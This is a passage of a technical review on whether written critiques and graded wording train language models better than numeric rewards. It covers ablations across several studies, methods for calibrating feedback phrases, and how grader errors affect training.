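The gains from richer wording range from nothing to more than 40 points, and the largest come from two methods by Song and colleagues. One of them, RLTF-FM, trains the policy to predict critiques. It reached 88.0% on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. On a shortest-path puzzle, the two methods reached 83.0% and 90.5%, against 38.5% for GRPO.

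Their gains in mathematics are much smaller. With a second set of training problems, MATH500 accuracy rose from 55.8% to 59.8% with RLTF-SD and 63.6% with RLTF-FM. The best result on AIME 2024, a 30-problem contest, was 8.8% against 5.8% for GRPO, a difference of about one problem. Song and colleagues point out that their puzzle tests closely match the training tasks, while the math tests don't. A critique of one puzzle probably also helps with the next puzzle of the same kind.

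Luo and colleagues gave both methods the same judge, so their comparison isolates the effect of words unusually well. The methods essentially tied on three general reasoning benchmarks, where the feedback-conditional policy averaged 47.8% and GRPO, after a first stage of training on correct answers, averaged 47.5%. A tie would be expected if the second premise mostly fails, since their judge may describe an answer only with adjectives and adverbs, which add little to a score.

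Small changes to the training setup also changed the results by more than the 0.3-point margin. In ablations, the feedback-conditional policy reached 35.3% in mathematics with the default settings and 38.7% with a larger batch of prompts and four updates per batch. Replacing the reviewer-style comments with the vaguer remarks of an ordinary user lowered the score by 2.5 points, so the quality of the wording seems to matter.

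Ye and colleagues compared training on a coach's notes with training on a judge's score, using two policies, two feedback models and five tests of open-ended writing. The coach did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons and tied in one. It lost only when GPT-4o gave feedback to Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a response beats one from GPT-4 Turbo. In that comparison, the coach reached 37.4% and the judge 38.2%. When Qwen3-8B was its own feedback model, the coach won the same test by 40.0% to 37.3%.

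Many of the leads are under one point. The largest was on WildBench, which is scored from −100 to 100. OLMo-3-7B scored 46.2 there with GPT-4o as its coach and 40.3 with GPT-4o as its judge. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and graded the answers on every test, so the results may partly reflect its biases, though Ye and colleagues saw the same trends with a stronger evaluator.

### Detailed feedback against a one-line verdict

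The comparisons above change several things at once. Methods that use critiques often also sample more responses, add a revision step and update the model differently. A cleaner test keeps everything else the same and replaces each critique with a sentence that contains no more information than the score.

Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with one of two fixed sentences, "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". They trained on Knights and Knaves puzzles and on mathematics, and on both, RLTF-SD did clearly worse with the fixed sentences than with critiques. Since the training method stayed the same, the difference must come from the content of the critiques.

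In a repeat of the test using standard reinforcement learning on two-turn conversations, the critiques made almost no difference to first attempts at Knights and Knaves, because this method mostly trains the second attempt.

Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of detail in Critique-GRPO, again averaging over eight benchmarks:

| Feedback for revisions | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No revisions, scores only | 42.66% | 64.46% |
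| "The generated solution is incorrect." | 44.62% | 66.03% |
| Verdict and correct answer | 45.30% | 66.29% |
| Step-by-step critique | 47.08% | 68.26% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the one-line verdict adds 1.96 points even though it contains no more information than the reward. This gain must come from the extra attempts at failed problems and from how the algorithm learns from them. Replacing the verdict with a full critique adds another 2.46 points, so a little over half of the total gain depends on the critique's content. The proportion is similar for Qwen3-8B.

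A second ablation adds the parts of the method one at a time. Starting from 42.66%, including one random revision written with a step-by-step critique raises the average by only 0.6 points. Choosing correct revisions first adds another 0.7, and giving extra weight to tokens that are unlikely under the policy adds 3.1. The critiques contribute more than 0.6 points, because the extra weighting needs revisions to work on. But the one-line verdict with the full method (44.62%) still beats step-by-step critiques without the extra weighting (43.95%), so the choice of update matters about as much as the wording.

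The average gain for Qwen2.5-7B also depends heavily on two small tests. The model trained on step-by-step critiques solved 25 of 40 problems on AMC 2023 and 6 of 30 on AIME 2024, compared with 16 and 4 for the model trained on scores alone. Because each benchmark counts equally in the average, these 11 additional problems account for about 3.7 points of the 4.4-point gain. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the model trained on scores did slightly better, at 78.4% against 77.8%. The gains for Qwen3-8B are spread more evenly, but the same two tests still account for 2.5 of its 3.8 points.

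Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on their recommender system, with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy and Qwen3-30B as the simulated customer. The control without comments trained on the same number of recommendations. Results were about the same as the control's when the customer could only say "I like it" or "I do not like it", but better with full comments. On phone-accessory data, the item a person chose next was among the top ten recommendations 5.25% of the time, compared with 4.77% for an existing method that started from the same model and used only scores.

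In another test, the policy received comments that a different simulated customer had written about the same item. These comments had the usual length, style and subject but did not fit the original customer, and the policy did worse than with no comments. Extra text in the prompt is therefore not enough to produce the gain.

The recommender gets its comments from an unusually well-informed simulated customer, which has access to the person's past ratings, the reasons behind them and other people's reviews of the item, while the policy gets only a list of item codes. In one example, the policy recommends *Twilight* to a reader of *The Hobbit* and *Harry Potter*. The customer rates it 2 out of 5 and asks for less romance and more adventure, and the policy switches to *The Lightning Thief*. The comment contains facts about the reader and the book that the score was not based on, so part of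 the advantage may come from the additional data and not from using words.

### Stronger critics

The critic in Song and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-235B, has about 29 times as many parameters as the Llama policy. A critic that can solve the problem can include parts of the solution in its critique, so the policy learns from a larger model's reasoning, while the model trained on scores does not. Replacing the critiques with "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't show whether the critic's diagnosis or its hints helped, because it removes both.

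Other experiments suggest that a stronger critic isn't necessary. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with three different critics:

| Critic | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 46.79% |
| GPT-4o | 47.08% |
| DeepCritic-7B, a small model trained to critique mathematics | 47.98% |

The smallest critic gave the best result. Qwen3-8B scored nearly as high when it critiqued its own answers (68.13%) as when GPT-4o critiqued them (68.26%).

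Ye and colleagues found similar results. When Qwen3-8B served as its own feedback model, coaching beat scoring by 0.8 points on held-out user requests. When GPT-4o gave the feedback instead, the lead shrank to 0.3. For OLMo-3-7B, the same switch increased the lead from 1.1 to 1.4. GPT-4o had some influence in every case because it wrote the rubrics. The coach and the judge both used them, but the judge could pass on only a number, while the coach's notes could include what a good answer should contain.

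Their ablation with a smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B, suggests that this matters. As the last section described, the rubric alone worked almost as well as the coach's notes. The judge's full critique, which discusses the response criterion by criterion, did no better than the rubric (67.9 against 68.1). In this experiment, comments on a particular response worked slightly better than a general description of a good one, but only when the coach first turned them into advice.

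Training with the raw critiques also lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 68.0% to 64.6%, while it was 68.8% after training with the coach's notes. Ye and colleagues think that a critique in the prompt makes the model predict text more like a reviewer of an answer than its writer, and that the policy learns to do the same during training.

### More attempts and denser updates

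Methods with text may also do better simply because they use more computation. Song and colleagues addressed this with the two-turn baseline, which also gets critiques and second attempts. It showed no benefit on Knights and Knaves, where it solved 35.2% of the puzzles on the first try, slightly fewer than GRPO with single attempts. On Binary Matrix, another puzzle, it captured nearly all of the benefit, reaching 95.0% compared with 97.6% for RLTF-SD and 12.5% for GRPO.

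In the recommender experiment, a run with comments took 1.47 times as long as the baseline run, but the baseline needed about 1.9 times as many steps to reach a particular reward. If the extra time was spread evenly over the steps, comments cut the time to reach that reward by about a quarter.

SDPO needs no extra responses because it only re-scores those the policy has already written. Hübotter and colleagues report that it reached GRPO's final accuracy on LiveCodeBench with a quarter as many generated responses. But SDPO also gives each token its own advantage, while GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. This difference alone could speed up learning, even if the feedback contained no more information than a score.

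There is good evidence that richer wording beats the bare score. Hübotter and colleagues trained models on science questions and tool use, where the grader returned only a number and SDPO used the policy's own successful attempts as feedback. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, though GRPO scored higher on biology with both of the models they tried.

One experiment on programming problems separated the effect of denser updates from the effect of the feedback's content. It averaged SDPO's advantages over all the tokens in a response, so that each response got a single number, as in GRPO. This version did worse than normal SDPO but still clearly beat GRPO. Denser updates therefore explain part of SDPO's gain, and the rest comes from what the model reads in the feedback.

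That feedback includes test output and the policy's own successful programs. The next table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy after 60 training steps with different feedback in the self-teacher's prompt. Its accuracy before training was 27.9%.

| Feedback | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9% |
| A successful program from the same group | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

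The table probably gives the best estimate of what execution feedback contributes. Execution feedback adds 5.7 points when the policy already has access to its own solutions, with no stronger model involved and no change to the update. Test output alone scored slightly below GRPO's 41.2%, although GRPO trained for longer. A successful program, which the code can find from pass or fail alone, was at least as useful as an error message. The two seem to work best together because the error message covers problems the policy has not yet solved.

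Error messages have their clearest advantage on very hard problems. Hübotter and colleagues selected programming questions where the chance of even one success in 64 attempts was below 3%. SDPO trained on the feedback from each failure and found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

### Execution feedback with no benefit

Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, tested SDPO on KernelBench, where a model has to write fast programs for graphics processors. The policy was GPT-OSS-120B, which Barnes had first trained with GRPO on 80 similar tasks. Barnes then adapted it to five new ones. In one version, the self-teacher's prompt contained the compiler's report, any error messages, the program's speed and, if available, a correct solution. In the other, it contained only the task. The results show the share of programs that were both correct and faster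 than the reference:

| Random seed | With execution feedback | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 35.6% | 38.8% |
| 43 | 18.8% | 23.8% |
| 44 | 24.4% | 28.8% |
| Mean | 26.3% | 30.4% |

The results vary widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 8.6 and 7.6 points, about twice the difference between the means. But within each seed, the version with feedback did worse by 3 to 5 points. It seems fairly safe to conclude that feedback didn't help on these five tasks, but not that it would hurt on others.

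Barnes suggests that the text was redundant because speed is already a detailed score. The first premise also looks weak here. By the end of the initial training, 98.4% of the policy's programs were correct, so there were probably few errors to report. The policy still had to learn how to make programs faster, and a measured running time doesn't show how.

The control without feedback may be close to no training at all. SDPO learns from the difference between predictions with and without feedback, and there should be almost no difference when the self-teacher sees only the task. With seed 42, the model scored 37.5% before adaptation and 38.8% after adapting without feedback. GRPO did little better in the same setting. With that seed, its accuracy rose to 42.5% after two updates and fell to 36.3% after the third. Brief training of any kind seems to achieve little on these tasks, so they are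 poorly suited to testing whether verbal feedback works better than scores.

### What the learner needs

The third premise, that the policy can use the text, depends partly on the model's size. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO beat GRPO by a wide margin with Qwen3-8B but only slightly with Qwen3-0.6B. In the Qwen2.5 family, SDPO beat GRPO with the 7B model but lost to it with the 1.5B model. They conclude that a model must be good at learning from its prompt before it can teach itself this way.

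Critique-GRPO shows no such trend. Its lead over plain GRPO was 5.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, 4.5 for Qwen3-8B and 4.0 for Qwen3-32B. Its scalar reward may explain the difference from SDPO. If a small model misreads a critique and writes a bad revision, Critique-GRPO gives the revision no credit, whereas SDPO trains directly on the misreading.

The training objective matters as well. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on tool-use tasks with one objective for predicting the environment's responses and another for self-distillation. The two objectives worked well together. With prediction alone, the model scored lower on both benchmarks than it had before training, so a model can learn to predict the feedback its actions will produce without learning to choose better actions.

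Text feedback may also add little for very capable models. Barnes suggests that a model with 120 billion parameters may already be able to predict what an error message would contain. If so, text should help most when a model can interpret the feedback but could not have predicted it. Which models benefit would depend on the task, and harder problems should extend the benefit to larger models.

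## Whether graded wording means what the score meant

A script can write "mostly correct" for every score of 0.7, but the model may not treat the phrase like a 0.7. *Calibrated wording* is wording whose effect on the learner rises and falls in step with the score it reports. It has to pass three tests:

- order: a better score never gets a weaker phrase
- spacing: equal gaps between scores have similar effects
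- consistency: a phrase means the same across tasks and models

Suppose a script replaces a score of 3 with "fair", 5 with "decent" and 7 with "good". If "fair" encourages the model more than "decent" does, the list fails the order test. If "decent" and "good" encourage it almost equally and "fair" encourages it far less, the list fails the spacing test. If "good" is strong praise for an essay but weak praise for a program, the list fails the consistency test.

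In GRPO, numeric rewards automatically pass the first two tests because the advantage within a group is a linear function of the reward, but graded wording may fail them.

### Learned and inherited meaning

If a bug made a script write "good" about faulty functions and "bad" about correct ones, a feedback-conditional policy would learn the swapped meanings, because it learns what "good" means from the responses the script called good. With enough training, the policy could give users correct functions when they asked for bad ones. A self-distilling model relies on what "good" meant in its earlier training, and nothing in the update corrects that meaning, so the same bug would teach it to keep the faults in its functions.

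If training succeeds perfectly, the responses a feedback-conditional policy writes to a prompt when given "good" have the same average score as the responses to that prompt that earned "good" in the training data. A script that picks phrases by score therefore passes the order test on the prompts and phrases in that data. But when a problem is so hard that no response earned "good", the policy has to extrapolate from other problems.

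The two kinds of meaning also mix, because a feedback-conditional policy starts with the ordinary meanings of the feedback phrases. The hope that it can combine "correct but slow" with "fast but wrong" depends on those meanings.

### One model under four kinds of feedback

Luo and colleagues tested whether their feedback-conditional policy responds to the wording of feedback by putting different feedback in the prompt and measuring accuracy on MATH500. For comparison, they told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model without this training, to expect the same critiques of its answers.

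| Feedback in the prompt, in brief | Accuracy, feedback-conditional policy | Responses containing code | Accuracy, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 76.2% |
| "Neutral": correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 77.5% |
| Correct and clear, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 76.6% |
| Negative: incoherent, incomplete and unfocused | 17.1% | 55.6% | 77.4% |

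The policy has learned to tell praise from condemnation. With the positive phrase, it scores about 5 points above the base model's 63.8%, and with the negative phrase, about 47 points below.

The results don't test spacing, though, because the "neutral" phrase isn't halfway between the others. It calls the answer correct, as do the first and third phrases. The policy's accuracy ranges from 68.5% to 53.9% under these three phrases, but it should be about the same if the policy took "correct" literally. Perhaps the judge was wrong about correctness more often when it also criticized the answer, or the policy learned that criticism tends to go with wrong answers.

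A learned phrase also takes on the meaning of whatever else its training examples had in common. The negative phrase doesn't mention code, yet it more than doubles the share of responses that contain code, and those responses are more than twice as long as the ones under the positive phrase. Presumably the bad answers in the training data were often long and full of code.

The instruction-tuned model's accuracy barely changes with the critique it expects, and is slightly higher when it expects the negative one. The model may still be able to tell "accurate" from "incoherent", because it was already trained to answer correctly, and expecting a bad review seems to have little influence on that. The result is also weak evidence about self-distillation, where the words describe an earlier attempt that the model should improve on.

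The style of the wording matters too. As the last section mentioned, the version trained on casual, user-style remarks lost 2.5 points in mathematics, though it still scored 5.8 points above the untrained model. One of the casual remarks begins "I'm not completely sure about the logic", which could fit many answers of different quality. But style may not account for the whole loss. The judge writes the casual remark before its analysis of the answer, so the remarks may be less accurate as well as vaguer.

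These measurements come from a model trained on graded wording. The studies below of adjectives, scale labels and probability words took place outside training. They show how people or models turn words into numbers or actions, which is suggestive, but they don't measure how large an update a phrase would cause.

### How people read graded words

*How good is "good"?* (Smith, 2018) reports a YouGov survey in which people in Britain rated descriptions from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). "Good" averaged 6.92, "excellent" 8.95 and "perfect" 9.16. The gap between "good" and "excellent" is about 2 points, while the gap between "excellent" and "perfect" is about 0.2. A script that used these three words for scores of 6, 8 and 10 would fail the spacing test with British readers, because equal steps in score would become unequal steps in wording.

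YouGov ran the same survey in the United States:

| Word | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.16 | 8.75 |
| Excellent | 8.95 | 8.67 |
| Mediocre | 4.29 | 4.28 |
| Terrible | 1.75 | 2.23 |
| Very bad | 1.76 | 2.22 |
| Abysmal | 1.21 | 2.55 |

Britons rate "abysmal" the worst of these words, but Americans rate "very bad" and "terrible" lower, so a list can pass the order test with one group of readers and fail it with another. "Mediocre" means almost exactly the same in both countries.

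Averages can also hide disagreement. In Britain, "average" and "not bad" have nearly the same mean, 5.09 and 5.13, but 66% of people gave "average" exactly 5, compared with 33% for "not bad". "Average" would be the safer choice for a middle score.

Questionnaire labels aren't evenly spaced either. Hancock and Volante (2020), in *Quantifying the qualities of language*, asked students to place agreement labels on a scale from −100 to +100. "Slightly agree" averaged 26, "mildly agree" 32, "somewhat agree" 39, "moderately agree" 47, "agree" 64 and "strongly agree" 90. The steps range from about 6 to 26 points, although questionnaires are usually scored as if the steps were equal. The labels also aren't symmetrical around zero, since "strongly disagree" averaged only −71.

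People may differ in similar ways when they use labels to rate real things. For *ODAQ* (2024), listeners in two laboratories rated the sound quality of processed audio on a 100-point scale with labels such as "poor" and "excellent". American listeners rated some versions about 6 to 12 points higher than German listeners. *ODAQ* suggests that the two groups may read the labels differently, but did not test this.

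Feedback such as "probably correct" uses probability words, which researchers have studied for decades. According to the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A judge that writes "possibly correct" therefore tells a human reader very little about how likely the answer is to be correct.

### How language models read them

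Language models have learned much of this structure from human text. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a probability for each of 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but tended to assign higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% in an older synthesis of human studies. That difference may be due as much to the benchmark as to the models, since Hancock and Volante's students gave "possible" an average of 53%.

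Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converts between numbers and phrases consistently. They gave the model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the phrase stands for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. A model that always answered 50 would be off by about 25. Llama3-8B was off by 27.7 and Mistral-7B by 27.0, and Mistral-7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

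This is a concern for self-distillation, because many of the training experiments use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If a small model can't translate reliably between words and numbers, its inherited meanings may be too unstable for fine grades. The test isn't decisive, though, since a model could respond sensibly to "mostly correct" as feedback on code without being able to convert the phrase to a number.

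Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, comes closer to training by measuring what a model does in response to a word. Claude Haiku 4.5 received requests such as that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation, and had to set the share of their time. Ten adverbs led to only five different median shares:

- "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%
- "moderately" led to 45%, less than "slightly"
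- "drastically" and "dramatically" led to 70%
- the other three led to values in between

The order is roughly right, but the model doesn't distinguish among four of the weak words, and "moderately" is out of place. Tabach suggests that the model may have read "moderately" as a request for restraint.

The effect of a word also depended on the current share. When that share was 0% or 5%, the typical gap between the weaker and stronger words was about 40 percentage points, but when it was 75%, all ten words led to 80%. Something similar could happen in training if a model that already writes good answers has little room to respond to finer praise. A phrase list that passes the spacing test early in training might then fail it later.

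### When the judge chooses the words

A fixed list at least attaches the same phrase to the same score every time, which a judge that writes freely may not do. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared comments by teachers and three language models on 3,041 student answers in computer science. It measured tone with a word-based tool that scores text from −1 to +1. For answers that teachers graded 0 to 2 out of 10, the teachers' comments averaged −0.07, while the models' averaged between +0.17 and +0.26. The teachers' tone rose to +0.45 for the best answers, but the models' tone hardly changed with the grade.

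About half of the models' comments on the worst answers included praise, compared with 22.6% of the teachers' comments. A policy trained on such comments could easily treat a failing answer as a decent one. However, a comment can sound helpful and still point out a fault, as in "You should explain how the test fails." One of the three models also scored answers more than a point too high on average, so some of its positive comments may have matched its own scores.

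Models can also use graded words unusually when they describe their own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions of confidence. They then fitted a value to each expression GPT-4o used, based on how often its answers to science questions were correct:

| GPT-4o's expression | Value that fits its accuracy | Human rating |
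|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| Very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |

"I think" was a slightly better sign of a correct answer than "almost certain". The exact values may be unreliable, because two other expressions also have a fitted value of exactly 0.355 and "likely" has a value of 0, which suggests few examples of each. The study also covers only words the model writes, and the same model might read "very likely" much as people do. Still, if a judge writes "very likely correct" about a response, the judge's score or track record is a better guide to the phrase's meaning than the dictionary definition.

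### Calibrating a phrase list

A phrase list can be tested and repaired before training. The procedure below does this for a self-distilling model by measuring the implied advantage, which is the change in a response's log-probability when feedback is added to the prompt. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* offers some support for this measure, since the implied advantages matched the true ones in its small corridor game. The full procedure seems untested in published experiments.

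1. Collect a few hundred responses with known scores, covering the whole scale and several kinds of task.
2. Put the problem, one response and one phrase into a prompt, and compute the log-probability that the model writes the same response again.
3. Subtract the log-probability from an identical prompt without the phrase. The result is the phrase's implied advantage for that response.
4. Repeat this for every phrase with every response, and average the results for each phrase.
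5. Merge or replace phrases that are out of order or too close together.
6. Measure the new list on fresh responses, because the best of many candidate phrases may have won by luck.

The response has to be in the prompt, or "mostly correct" has nothing to refer to. There is a mathematical reason as well. For responses sampled from the policy, the average of

log π(*y* | *x*, *c*) − log π(*y* | *x*)

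is minus the KL divergence between the two distributions, which can never be positive. If the response were missing from the prompt, even "excellent" would have an average effect of zero or less. SDPO normally leaves the failed attempt out. This suits an error message, which makes sense by itself, but not a grade. *Retrospective In-Context Learning* solved the problem in one experiment by using feedback that names the earlier action and says whether to keep or change it.

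Showing the response creates a different problem, because models tend to repeat text from their prompts. The subtraction in step 3 mostly removes this effect, since the response appears in both prompts.

Step 4 tests every phrase on the same responses so that any differences in the results come from the phrases. But the model may ignore a plainly false grade, such as "poor" for a flawless program, so the final list is also worth checking on responses that actually deserve each phrase.

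The numbers in this example are made up:

| First phrase | Score it reports | Implied advantage | New phrase | Implied advantage | Perfectly even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 | −2.0 | Poor | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Fair | 3 | −0.1 | Weak | −1.2 | −1.05 |
| Decent | 5 | −0.5 | Acceptable | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Good | 7 | +0.9 | Good | +0.9 | +0.85 |
| Excellent | 9 | +1.0 | Excellent, nothing to fix | +1.8 | +1.8 |

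On the first list, "fair" and "decent" are out of order. "Good" and "excellent" differ by only 0.1, which could be chance if each average has a margin of error of 0.15. The new phrases are in the right order, and the steps between neighboring phrases range from 0.8 to 1.2, compared with −0.4 to 1.9 on the first list.

If no one finds better wording, the script can use one phrase for both 3 and 5, which leaves the scale with one fewer level. *Isotonic regression*, a standard statistical method, does much the same with numbers by replacing out-of-order neighbors with their average, here −0.3. Duan and colleagues used it to adjust GPT-4o's confidence values, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.131 to 0.028.

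The consistency test requires a separate average for each kind of task. Suppose "good" has an implied advantage of +1.6 for programs and +0.2 for essays. With equal numbers of each, the average is the +0.9 in the table, which looks fine, but the word barely affects the model's essays. The script would need a stronger word for essays or a separate list.

With a long list, some phrases will have too few examples for a reliable average. Duan and colleagues handled rare expressions by adding a penalty to their fitting procedure:

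γ · *W* · (*c*₁ − *c*₂)²

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the values of two expressions, *W* is their similarity, and γ sets the strength of the penalty, which pulls similar expressions toward similar values. But the similarity measure compares short sequences, apparently of letters, and this would be risky for grades. "Correct" and "incorrect" share five of their seven distinct three-letter sequences. A measure based on meaning would be safer.

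A list that works for one model may need changes for another. Duan and colleagues applied values fitted to one model to the answers of others, and measured how often a correct answer got a higher value than an incorrect one. The results ranged from 60% to 72%, where chance is 50%, so the models use confidence words in partly similar ways. A model's reading of a phrase may also shift during training, which is a reason to repeat the measurement periodically.

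A simple way to test a feedback-conditional policy is to put each phrase in the prompt, sample responses and grade them. The implied advantage of a response under its own phrase is the wrong measure for this kind of model, because a bad response should become *more* likely when the prompt contains the phrase for bad responses. If "good" produces worse responses than "decent", the remedy is to label the training data more consistently, since the model can learn almost any word for any grade.

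### Putting the digits in the prompt

The script could avoid choosing words by writing "Score: 7 out of 10". Digits have an obvious order and nominally equal steps. A feedback-conditional policy could learn them as labels, much as Quark's models learned invented symbols. A self-distilling model could use them only if the meaning they acquired in earlier training affects its answers. The experiment by Kwon and colleagues is discouraging, because reversing the scores in the prompt barely changed how much models improved.

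Models can follow a number precisely if it is the value they have to set. When Tabach asked for an exact share of time instead of "slightly more", the model set exactly that share. But a score of 7 only rates the answer, so the model still has to work out what would make it an 8.

The meaning of a number also depends on its scale. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz and colleagues (1991) asked people how successful they had been in life. The average was 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, but on a scale from −5 to +5 it was equivalent to 7.3 out of 10. The negative numbers may have made the low end sound like failure rather than a lack of success.

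Language models show similar effects. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length or whether it included negative numbers, moved the average rating by about a tenth of the scale. It also moved about 20% of texts into a different category, for instance from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic". Giving the models detailed rubrics didn't reduce these shifts.

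When Kim and colleagues changed only the numbers on a judge's scale, 19.9% of scores on tasks that call for judgment moved by more than a tenth of the scale, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. Numeric scores may therefore be least dependable for essays and advice, which can't be scored by counting passed tests.

All three studies concern scores that people or models give, not how a model in training would react to reading one. They are still a reason not to assume that "+2 on a scale from −5 to +5" and "7 out of 10" have the same effect. The calibration procedure also works for numbers, with "3 out of 10" and "5 out of 10" in place of "weak" and "acceptable".

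For programs, "7 of 10 tests passed" seems better than a bare number or "mostly correct" because it includes both what was counted and the maximum.

### Wording relative to the task's difficulty

People interpret graded words according to what they expect. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes experiments in which the same probability phrase suggested a higher probability for a common event than for a rare one. A model that learned from human text may similarly take "good" to mean a higher score on an easy problem than on a hard one. The wording would then fail the consistency test even if the script always used "good" for the same score.

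One solution is to compare a response with other attempts at the same problem, as the prompt-relative bins did, and to state the comparison in the feedback, writing "better than most attempts at this problem" instead of "good".

Relative phrases may also be easier to space evenly. In Smith's survey, "above average" scored 6.62 and "below average" 3.38, the same distance from the midpoint, whereas "good" and "bad" were not symmetrical.

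Liu and colleagues trained models on comparisons of this kind. They showed a model one labeled summary before training it to write the other, so "good" came with an example of something worse. Human raters found its summaries more accurate than those of a model trained with labels alone in 38.4% of cases and less accurate in 26.7%; the rest were ties. The gain may come from the extra example as much as from the comparative wording.

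With relative wording, the best of four broken programs would earn praise. As the policy improves, "better than most attempts" also comes to mean a higher standard, so a feedback-conditional policy trained on old and new data would learn a mixture of the two standards.

A script can report both the result and how it compares with other attempts, as in "7 of 10 tests passed. Most attempts at this problem pass at least 9." The first sentence has the same literal meaning however hard the task is, and the second shows the model that this attempt was below the usual standard.

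## How grader mistakes travel through words and through numbers

A grader can make several kinds of mistakes, some of which affect the policy only through verbal feedback. The examples in this table use the flawed median function, which mishandles even-length and empty lists, and a correct version.

| Mistake | Example | Effect on a numeric reward | Effect on the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict at random | The test server sometimes times out and fails the correct function | 0 instead of 1 | "Incorrect" instead of "correct" |
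| Wrong verdict with a pattern | The judge favors long functions | Long functions always earn too much | Long functions always earn too much praise |
| Right verdict, wrong explanation | The judge rejects the flawed function but blames the line that sorts the list | None | The policy reads that it should stop sorting |
| Invented fault | The judge claims that the correct function crashes on negative numbers | A lower score, if the judge acts on its claim | The policy reads about a bug that doesn't exist |

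Template feedback can pass on wrong verdicts, but it contains no explanation that could be wrong. A critique can pass on all four mistakes.

Graders often make mistakes, and the kind of mistake depends on the grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. When rules that compare final answers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers, for example because "0.5" doesn't match "1/2". On the MATH-500 benchmark, one such rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An AI judge on the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

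### Random errors in a numeric reward

Let *r* be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The grader accepts a wrong response with probability *a*, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability *b*, the false-negative rate. Suppose these rates depend on nothing except whether the response is correct. A correct response then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, or in one formula

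expected reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) · *r*

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant *a*. With *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.2 and 30% of responses correct, the average reward is 0.31. In a large group, a correct response has an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.31 = +0.49 and a wrong one has 0.1 − 0.31 = −0.21, before any division by the standard deviation. A perfect grader would give +0.7 and −0.3. The noisy grader's advantages are 70% of those, so the expected update shrinks but keeps its direction.

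Statisticians call the factor 1 − *a* − *b* *Youden's J*. When J is zero, the grader's verdicts are no better than coin flips and the policy learns nothing. Training makes the policy worse when J is negative.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed a whole training run using a simplified model of GRPO. In this model, random grader errors change how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up, as long as *J* is positive. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when *J* is 0.5. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, adding artificial grading errors, and accuracy rose when *J* was above zero and fell when it was below.

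Their equations suggest that the slowdown is worse near the end of training. With a perfect grader, the share of wrong responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is the training time, but if the grader sometimes rejects correct responses, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/*t*. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When 99% of responses are correct and the grader is perfect, the rewards hardly vary, so the division magnifies the penalty for the rare mistake, and the average advantages of correct and wrong responses are about 10 apart. With the noisy grader above, the rewards vary a lot even among correct responses, so the gap is only 1.7.

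Random errors can therefore lower accuracy in a training run of limited length. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on MATH-500 without reward errors and 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. In another, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

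False positives also seem to do more damage than false negatives. With *J* at 0.3, Rad and colleagues' policy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean training. The standard deviation probably explains part of this difference too. If only 10% of responses are correct, a grader with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1 gives ones and zeros in fairly equal numbers, so GRPO divides by a standard deviation of 0.48. With the two rates swapped, most rewards are zero and GRPO divides by 0.34, which makes the useful part of the update about 40% larger.

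### The same errors in a template

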